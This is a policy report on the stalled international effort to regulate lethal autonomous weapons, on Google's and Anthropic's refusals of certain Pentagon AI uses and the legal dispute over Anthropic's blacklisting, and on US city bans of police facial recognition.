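The tallies for 2023 are from Stop Killer Robots. In 2024 the United Nations recorded 166 votes in favour in the full General Assembly. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and fifteen states abstained, including China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the 2025 committee vote. In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

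Support was about as high at the start as it was later, so the votes do not show that the campaign won over new governments. The main change was in the opposition, and the change of administration in the United States mattered more to the treaty's prospects than the 160 supporting votes. The United States had neither opposed the 2024 resolution nor abstained, but in December 2025 it voted against the new one, together with Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. It had also turned against a companion resolution on military AI, which it said risked creating a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the US opposition to President Trump's call for American dominance in AI.

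The resolutions had modest practical effects. They led to a report by the Secretary-General in 2024 and two days of talks in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. The campaign complained that a few military powers had cut down the text of the 2024 resolution to keep formal work in the CCW. Russia had objected in 2023 that the Assembly was undermining the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to finish a draft "with a view to future negotiations".

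### The draft text of September 2026

The CCW's parties had agreed the mandate for that draft in 2023. They told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and kept revising a single text. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's research arm, Automated Decision Research, reports that the number of governments willing to negotiate on the basis of that text grew from 42 in September 2025 to 76 a year later. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership. The same researchers count 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in general, which is much easier to support than a specific text.

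Opponents were more prominent in the meetings than in these counts. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the experts' session in March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had declared no position. Russia spoke more than any other country.

The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced a consensus of 128 states, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts' report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply.

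Human Rights Watch reported that, at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others, the experts had deleted references to the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They had also narrowed the text from all international law to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution from the previous December, had affirmed that human rights law applies too. Human Rights Watch still thought enough of the text remained to begin negotiations.

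### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with an argument over the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia disputed the rights of observers. The decisive bargaining later took place in private. The United States proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

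Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side, which wanted the conference to begin negotiating a legally binding protocol to the CCW, like the one on blinding lasers. By midweek the campaign had counted 98 states in support. Stop Killer Robots' headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist, a legal news service, described the same 98 as supporting or open to negotiating such an instrument, which is a weaker claim.

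*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the proposal weakened. Løvold writes for a publication of Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the result, and some of his explanations come from talk in the corridors. But he quotes the successive drafts, and other news reports match his account of the outcome.

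| Time | What states were to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
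| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Each change removed a commitment. Replacing a protocol with an instrument meant that the result could be voluntary guidelines instead of rules that bind the states that join. Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" meant that diplomats could work on a text for years without expecting to adopt it. The words "by consensus" extended the veto to the next stage of the work. The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which disappeared between 2:00 and 3:30 a.m., described the two tiers of the campaign's demand. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had used almost the same phrase in his message to the conference.

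The proposed content of the future instrument also shrank. By Thursday evening the draft said it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Friday's "framework protocol" was meant as a compromise, but according to Løvold nobody seemed to know what it meant, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. The majority made most of its concessions after that, hoping to bring in Russia and the United States. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized him to accept negotiations of any kind, though some delegates suspected this was a tactic.

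The diplomats announced their agreement at 4:30 a.m. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and his foreign ministry defended the result as a "significant step forward", given that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". In 2023, Guterres and the Red Cross's president had asked states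 to complete a treaty by 2026, but states had not begun to negotiate one.

Thöni has a point that the mandates have progressed. The 2021 mandate covered "possible measures", the 2023 mandate covered elements of an instrument, and the new one covers an instrument. But the parties took five years to change the wording, and either Russia or the United States can still veto a binding text in 2028. The consensus rule Thöni cites explains why the conference could not do more, but it is also a good reason to negotiate somewhere else.

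### What the campaign gained without a treaty

The campaign has produced no binding international rule, but it has brought governments closer to a common understanding. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group that joined the campaign in 2015, credits the CCW talks with spreading the two-tier approach. In 2014 delegates were still arguing about what an autonomous weapon was, but in September 2026 all 128 parties accepted a description of the weapons and a statement that human control matters. That text does not yet bind any government, though a future treaty conference could begin with it.

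Governments have also taken national positions. In 2018 a Belgian parliamentary committee approved a resolution that the country's army should never use autonomous weapons. New Zealand's government promised in 2021 to build a coalition for a treaty. In 2020 the ethics council of Norway's sovereign wealth fund recommended that the fund not invest in companies that make autonomous weapons. In 2018 China joined the states calling for a ban, but it abstained in the Assembly votes of 2024 and 2025. Some companies promised not to work on such weapons, but Google withdrew its promise in 2025.

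The most consequential national rule, the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, owes little to the campaign. The department issued it in November 2012, within days of the publication of *Losing Humanity*, so officials must have drafted it earlier. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. The department reissued it in January 2023 and kept the human judgment standard. Because it is department policy, not a statute, a later secretary can rewrite it.

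The United States also launched a Political Declaration on responsible military AI in February 2023. More than 60 countries endorsed it, though the campaign called it feeble. By late 2025, Project Ploughshares saw no sign that the Trump administration intended to support even this voluntary document.

### Use on the battlefield

Meanwhile, armies have moved towards the weapons that the campaign wanted to prevent. A UN report on the war in Libya described Kargu-2 drones and other loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle until they find something to strike. Their users had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability the report called "fire, forget and find". The passage does not establish that any of these weapons killed a person without an operator's approval.

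The evidence from Ukraine is stronger but has a similar gap. In 2022 Russia reportedly used the KUB-BLA, a munition that an operator can steer by video or that can reportedly guide itself to a target. In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian airbases. People chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish the strike alone if the enemy jammed its signal. Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Guardian that his country was striving for "full autonomy". By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) described autonomous weapons as already in use in Ukraine. ABC News's report from Geneva in November was more guarded, citing activists who said that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but that armies had not adopted them widely.

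Technical and industrial obstacles, rather than the campaign, seem to be mostly responsible for the limited use of autonomous weapons. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to add autonomy. The American Replicator programme planned to field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025 but reportedly delivered only hundreds. China has tested drone swarms and built a carrier aircraft meant to release 100 drones.

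A treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would also not cover much of the current killing by drones. NPR reported that the UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, but people still controlled these weapons from a distance. Campaigners also object to software that recommends targets to an officer, such as the systems linked to civilian deaths in Gaza and Iran, but the usual definition of an autonomous weapon excludes it because a person formally approves each attack.

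### The case against a ban

Russia argues that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law already requires attackers, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish civilians from fighters and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Most governments at the conference replied that the law was not designed for automated targeting. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, told NPR that "you cannot hold a machine accountable" and that the commander remains responsible.

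Hinds's reply partly supports the Russian position, since it relies on a responsibility that commanders already have. The two sides disagree about what a commander must know and control before releasing the weapon. Existing law does not make clear whether she must know which vehicle it will hit, or only that it will look for tanks within ten kilometres during the next hour. All 128 parties have now accepted that compliance requires human control and judgment, so those that refuse a treaty are in effect arguing that each army should decide for itself how much is enough. That is not tolerable, because an army's mistakes with these weapons harm other countries' civilians.

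A more serious objection is that autonomy may save civilian lives. Russia, India and the United States made this argument at the CCW in July 2022, and Russia added that machines cannot "panic". Cuba's delegate answered that a human tendency to panic may be a good thing. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who debated Human Rights Watch in 2013 and 2015, has long argued that a robot does not have to fire first to protect itself, and so might eventually obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers.

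There is little public battlefield evidence to settle this, because armies have used few such weapons and seldom publish their errors. The comparison is also easy to skew by choosing a weak alternative. An autonomous drone might do better than an exhausted infantryman but worse than an equally precise drone whose operator can call off the strike. Arkin's argument therefore supports better sensors and guidance more clearly than it supports removing the operator. It is most persuasive where jamming or speed rules out an operator. The clearest example is ships' missile defences, which would fall into the regulated tier anyway.

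Some opponents of the weapons would not change their minds even if Arkin were right. Hinds called delegating life-and-death decisions to an algorithm a "moral red line", an objection that better technology could not remove. Anyone who takes that view has to accept that a ban might lead to more deaths in some battles. Others object because of who will get the weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, expects them to spread to criminals and armed groups, since some are easy to buy or build. A careful army's safety record would then be a poor guide to the weapons' overall effect. But armed groups would not sign a treaty, so on this argument a ban would help only if it reduced the supply of parts and finished weapons.

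Verification is probably the hardest practical problem. Inspectors can count landmines in a warehouse, but they could not tell from the outside whether a KUB-BLA drone will wait for its operator or attack by itself, and a software update could change that overnight. A government that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat as well. Project Ploughshares, which wants a treaty, concedes that the technology is now part of sensors, drones and command networks, and that few states are prepared to prohibit what they regard as the future of warfare.

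Supporters can answer that the landmine treaty has worked without intrusive inspections. Its parties report on their own stockpiles, and the campaign that won it still monitors their compliance. States could also require each weapon to record who authorised an attack and which targets it selected, for investigators to examine afterwards. This would help with governments that mostly want to comply, but would do little about one that hides its records. The experts deleted traceability from the September text, which makes even this weaker form of checking harder to obtain.

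### A treaty outside the CCW

In 2022 Human Rights Watch recommended repeating what Canada and Norway had done, or asking the General Assembly to start negotiations, as the Assembly had for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. In either forum, states could rule out vetoes from the start and set a deadline. After the November conference, Løvold too concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere.

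The CCW also offers a little-used route. Under Article 8 of the convention, any state or group of states can propose a protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General must then ask all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, at least 65 of the 128, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every country. Stop Killer Robots pointed this out in August 2026. Seventy parties had said they were ready to negotiate, which is enough on paper, but some of them may have meant negotiations that included the military powers. In September, Brazil delivered a joint statement for 47 states that referred to working towards "a consensus outcome". A majority can also call the conference without settling how it will adopt a text.

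A government would have to take the lead. Norway announced its cluster munitions process on the last day of the failed 2006 conference, but Løvold's account of the last night in Geneva names no government that made a similar offer. Leading would also be harder this time. Canada started with 75 governments that wanted a total ban on anti-personnel mines, whose victims were already filling hospitals in Cambodia and Angola. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons still disagree about how much to prohibit, and the September text does not address the campaign's demand for a ban on weapons that target people.

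It is unclear from earlier treaties how much a rule would achieve without the main military powers. Human Rights Watch argues that such treaties stigmatise a weapon even among states that stay out, and reports that many of the 47 countries that still had cluster munitions and had not joined the treaty banning them were phasing them out. The treaty banning nuclear weapons had 74 parties in October 2025, but the nuclear-armed states had declined to negotiate it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow either pattern. The best-documented examples of these weapons so far come from Russia, Ukraine and Türkiye, where the maker of the Kargu-2 is based. In the Assembly's 2024 vote, Russia opposed the resolution and Ukraine and Türkiye abstained, so a treaty among willing states might well begin without any of the three.

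## Employees and companies that refused military uses of AI

Anyone who builds or sells an AI system can refuse to supply it without waiting for a law or for many governments to agree to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Employees have leverage when they are hard to replace, because the company may lose more by angering them than by giving up a contract. A company has leverage when an army relies on its product and would need months to install another. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft similarly ended or paused sales of facial recognition in 2020. A refusal fails if a competitor supplies the same thing or if those who refused change their minds.

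### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI. Google helped the software pick out objects in thousands of hours of video taken over Iraq and Syria. The company called this work "nonoffensive" because its technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). Critics were not reassured, because software that finds a vehicle can also help someone decide to strike it.

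Google tried to conceal its contract by working through ECS Federal, a Virginia company, but the press disclosed Google's role in March 2018. Executives played down the contract as worth $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) found that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wanted Google to cancel the contract at once and adopt a policy against future military work. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

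On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. The evidence that the protest caused this decision is unusually good. The decision came within three months of the disclosure, press reports of the announcement attributed it to staff opposition, and Google gave up work it had expected to become lucrative. No court had ruled against the project, and there was no sign that the software had failed.

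The employees got only part of what they had asked for. Google let the contract run to its end instead of cancelling it. A week after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles, a non-binding promise not to develop AI for weapons or for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. The principles allowed other work for armed forces, such as cybersecurity and training, which the petition would have ended.

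The Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017. In spring 2018, researchers complained in an open letter about similar military contracts at Microsoft and Amazon. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, became Maven's main contractor. It turned the programme into a much larger product, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers select targets.

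Google deleted the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should help governments protect national security. In 2026 Google agreed to supply its Gemini models for the Pentagon's classified networks. About 1,000 employees signed a protest letter, but this time management did not give way. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the employees' leverage now appeared limited. They had fewer signatures than in 2018 and no company pledge to appeal to, and Google's closest competitors were also pursuing Pentagon business.

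### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, came into conflict with the Pentagon as a willing supplier. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, boasted that it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

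The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history of the dispute, most of which neither side contested. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use that applied to them allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

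Anthropic had a different kind of reason for each limit. Amodei, its chief executive, said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he thought such weapons might one day "prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help make them more reliable. He objected to mass domestic surveillance itself, even where it was legal. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, he wrote, and AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

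The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. If he was right, the two prohibitions would have restricted the department little in practice, and its objection was to letting a supplier write them.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, gave a more practical reason. He testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. No commander would want to do that during an attack. But Anthropic had offered the exception as a concession, and Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions.

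### The blacklisting and the lawsuits

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. Otherwise, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. On 26 February he publicly refused, but promised to help the department switch suppliers if it wished.

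The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred all military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

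OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Amodei called the deal's safety provisions "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. After the memo leaked, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth's January order applied to all three companies, so they presumably accepted some form of the clause Anthropic had refused.

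Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because the department had relied on two statutes whose challenges go to different courts. The rulings conflicted.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Suspended the bans while the case went on |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the second statute |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled the government's measures illegal |
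| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation under the second statute, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The department's justification consisted of a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Hegseth had already announced the result. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. He dropped the claim a week later, and the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it. The department then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin did not believe that either, because officials had kept seeking a contract with the company.

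The Washington court gave the government's judgment more weight. In April it compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability might be reason enough to see a risk, while the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

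The September majority found that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without suffering for it, and that the department had acted only after negotiations over the clause collapsed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, "The nub of this dispute was contractual" (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorise the designation.

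Katsas's timeline explains well why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth also tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Lin's account is more convincing on that second point.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by mid-November. In April, according to MeriTalk, the conflicting orders left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but still able to work for other agencies. Contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. The later rulings appear to have left that division in place.

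### Claude and Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The military was then using Claude inside the Maven Smart System to sort and analyse information, according to a BBC report cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). On 5 March Amodei, whose company Hegseth had just called a national security risk, promised to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with engineers to support them, so that troops would not lose their tools "in the middle of major combat operations".

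One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

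Amodei's ignorance is believable, because Lin found that Anthropic cannot see what the military types into Claude. This also meant the company could not check whether the military was keeping to Anthropic's two limits. Nobody has publicly established whether Claude processed information about the school, or whether a correct answer from it would have changed the outcome. If an officer approved the target, the strike did not involve a fully autonomous weapon, so both limits could have been in force and respected when the children died.

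### Whether the refusals worked

After Google withdrew from Maven, the programme moved to other contractors and grew, though it is unclear how much the change delayed it. The protest did keep Google's engineers out of weapons work for several years, which may be what many of the signatories cared about most.

Anthropic's refusal caused a longer and better-documented disruption. In March the department told its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days. In September officials still had classified work running on Claude and hoped to move all of it by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many systems contained it. A week later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced"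 with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar sells the system involved and has an interest in describing the change as painless, but no official has publicly contradicted him.

The department kept using Claude during the seven months between the order and the replacement, so its military use of AI did not pause. There is also no evidence that the refusal prevented autonomous attacks or mass surveillance. Parnell said the department had no plans for either, and if that was untrue, its current suppliers' contracts probably allow any lawful use.

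The dispute may also have reduced the leverage of the next company to refuse, because a department with several suppliers in place can drop any one of them faster. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that by April, small defence AI companies were suddenly taking calls from generals and investors.

However, the government had trouble doing without Anthropic. In April the company offered agencies its new model, Mythos, for defending computer networks. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was among the first to deploy it. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together. A supplier with a clearly better product keeps some bargaining power after a public break, but only until a competitor catches up.

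Anthropic told the court that if the bans took full effect, they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company to ask what the designation meant for them. Other companies will have noticed the financial risk of refusing, whatever the courts finally decide.

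The department would have faced far more pressure if OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two limits, because few companies can build models of this quality. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers took the department's work.

### Whether companies should set the limits

Hegseth argued against Anthropic that the president and the public, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces fight. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, also insisted that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling the military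 a tool it depends on and then reserving control over lawful uses of it, because commanders can't plan around a tool that may come with conditions.

There is a strong case against letting AI suppliers set the limits on military use. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If every supplier set its own limits, the rules of war would depend on whose software a military used, and a company could just as easily refuse to help defend an ally because it hoped to sell in the enemy's market. A writer in Small Wars Journal adds that Anthropic's scruples are selective, since it still sells technology that Amodei expects to destroy many office jobs. That may be a fair criticism of the company, but it has no bearing on whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets.

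Anthropic's defenders can reply that it never claimed the power Hegseth described. Amodei conceded that military decisions belong to the department, which was free to choose another contractor, and he offered to help it do so. A manufacturer that knows how its product fails may also say what it is unfit for. The department tests models itself, which gives it reason to weigh the company's warning rather than punish the company for giving it.

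Elected representatives had also decided less than Hegseth implied. The "any lawful use" clause came from a memo by an appointed official, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a department directive that the same official can rewrite. Believing that democratic institutions should set these limits is a good reason to want Congress to legislate on them, but a much weaker reason to want companies to sign whatever terms the department proposes.

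This reply depends on the government having other suppliers. If it does, one company's refusal is an ordinary business decision. But if only one company could provide something the country needed to defend itself, its conditions would be the veto that Hegseth complained of, and a legislature would be right to limit them. Anthropic was not the only option in February 2026, when Hegseth told Amodei that he "had many other vendors to choose from".

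## Bans on police facial recognition in American cities

Opponents of police facial recognition in the United States focused mostly on the police departments that buy it rather than the companies that sell it. A city council decides what its police department may buy and do, so a simple majority can end a use across the city without the consent of a technology company or a foreign government. San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019, and more than twenty cities had acted by the end of 2021.

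### How a face search works

An officer starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. Software reduces the face to a set of measurements, compares them with those of every photograph in a database, and returns the closest candidates with similarity scores. The database may hold mugshots, driver's licence photographs or, at Clearview AI, pictures copied from the public internet. Searching with a stored image is called *retrospective* facial recognition. *Live* facial recognition, the main target of the European campaign, matches faces in a camera feed as people pass.

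Errors can occur at every step. The probe image may be dark or blurred. Software trained on too few dark-skinned faces will be worse at telling them apart. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. Larger databases also produce more false matches. If a program confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million photographs should produce about ten false candidates, some of whom may look very like the culprit.

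Police can then arrest someone the software wrongly suggested. Detroit officers investigating a 2018 shop theft got Robert Williams's name from a face search. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news site, they showed six photographs to a shop employee who had not been present at the theft, and the employee picked Williams. Williams spent 30 hours in custody. In Florida, police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, for a crime in a city he had never visited. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the software had given his photograph a score of 93%. Such a score measures how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person.

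Dillon is one of 15 people in the country known to have been wrongfully arrested in cases involving facial recognition, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents him. The true number is probably higher, because police often leave facial recognition searches out of their reports. Miami officers who had identified protesters with the software, for example, wrote only that they had used "investigative means".

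### Two arguments for a ban

Campaigners made two arguments against the technology. The first was that it is inaccurate and biased. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. A federal study in 2019 found that most face-matching systems misidentified Black and Asian people significantly more often than white people.

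The other argument was that facial recognition is dangerous even if it never makes a mistake, because a government that can identify anyone from a photograph can find out who attended a protest or visited a clinic. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, said his biggest concern was that "it'll get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance" (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*).

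Most campaigns used both arguments. This probably helped to unite racial justice groups and privacy groups, but the accuracy argument lost force as developers improved their products. When the New Orleans council reconsidered its ban in July 2022, police officials cited newer tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that evaluates the software. The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell security equipment, wrote in *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) that the leading programs were by then 98% to 99% accurate overall and that the best showed "undetectable" differences between demographic groups. A council member who had voted for the ban only because of the error rates had much less reason to keep it.

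These test results do not establish how well the software performs in police work, since officers may have poor images or older programs, and wrongful arrests have continued. But advocates who base their case for a ban on inaccuracy now have to argue about image quality and lineup procedure, and those problems support better rules more than a ban.

The surveillance argument rests mostly on future harm, which weakens it. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local group, told Coda Story that in 2019 people had worried about the end of public anonymity, but by late 2022 they were asking "who cares about the future" when someone was stealing their car.

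### The wave of 2019 to 2021

San Francisco's ban grew out of an error by a licence plate reader. In 2009 the device wrongly flagged Denise Green's car as stolen, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle her lawsuits and began to review all its surveillance tools. Matt Cagle, an ACLU attorney, helped draft the resulting ordinance, and 25 privacy, civil rights and justice groups wrote in support. Mehrotra reported that it met little local opposition, although Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued for safeguards instead of a prohibition. The ordinance applied to city departments but not to companies, which could still use the technology and share what they found with the police.

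Similar coalitions formed elsewhere, usually around the ACLU's state affiliate. In Massachusetts, the affiliate obtained emails showing that Boston detectives had requested face searches from the state's driver's licence agency, although the city maintained it had never used the technology. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, describes those emails and lists eight bans in Massachusetts, more than in any other state. Fight for the Future, a national digital-rights group, kept a public map of the bans, which let organisers in one city point to bans elsewhere.

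San Francisco, Somerville, Brookline, Northampton and Cambridge had banned police use of facial recognition before the police murder of George Floyd in May 2020. The protests that followed helped the campaign considerably by giving councils a reason to vote quickly on ordinances that campaigners could supply ready-made. Boston passed its ban in June, and Jackson, Mississippi; Portland, Maine; and Portland, Oregon, had followed by mid-September.

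Portland, Oregon, passed the broadest ban, which also barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, which it had never lobbied before, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*. Banks, hotels and shops asked for exemptions through their trade groups.

About 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020, five more passed them in 2021, and none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Other totals differ slightly, depending on whether they include counties and partial bans.

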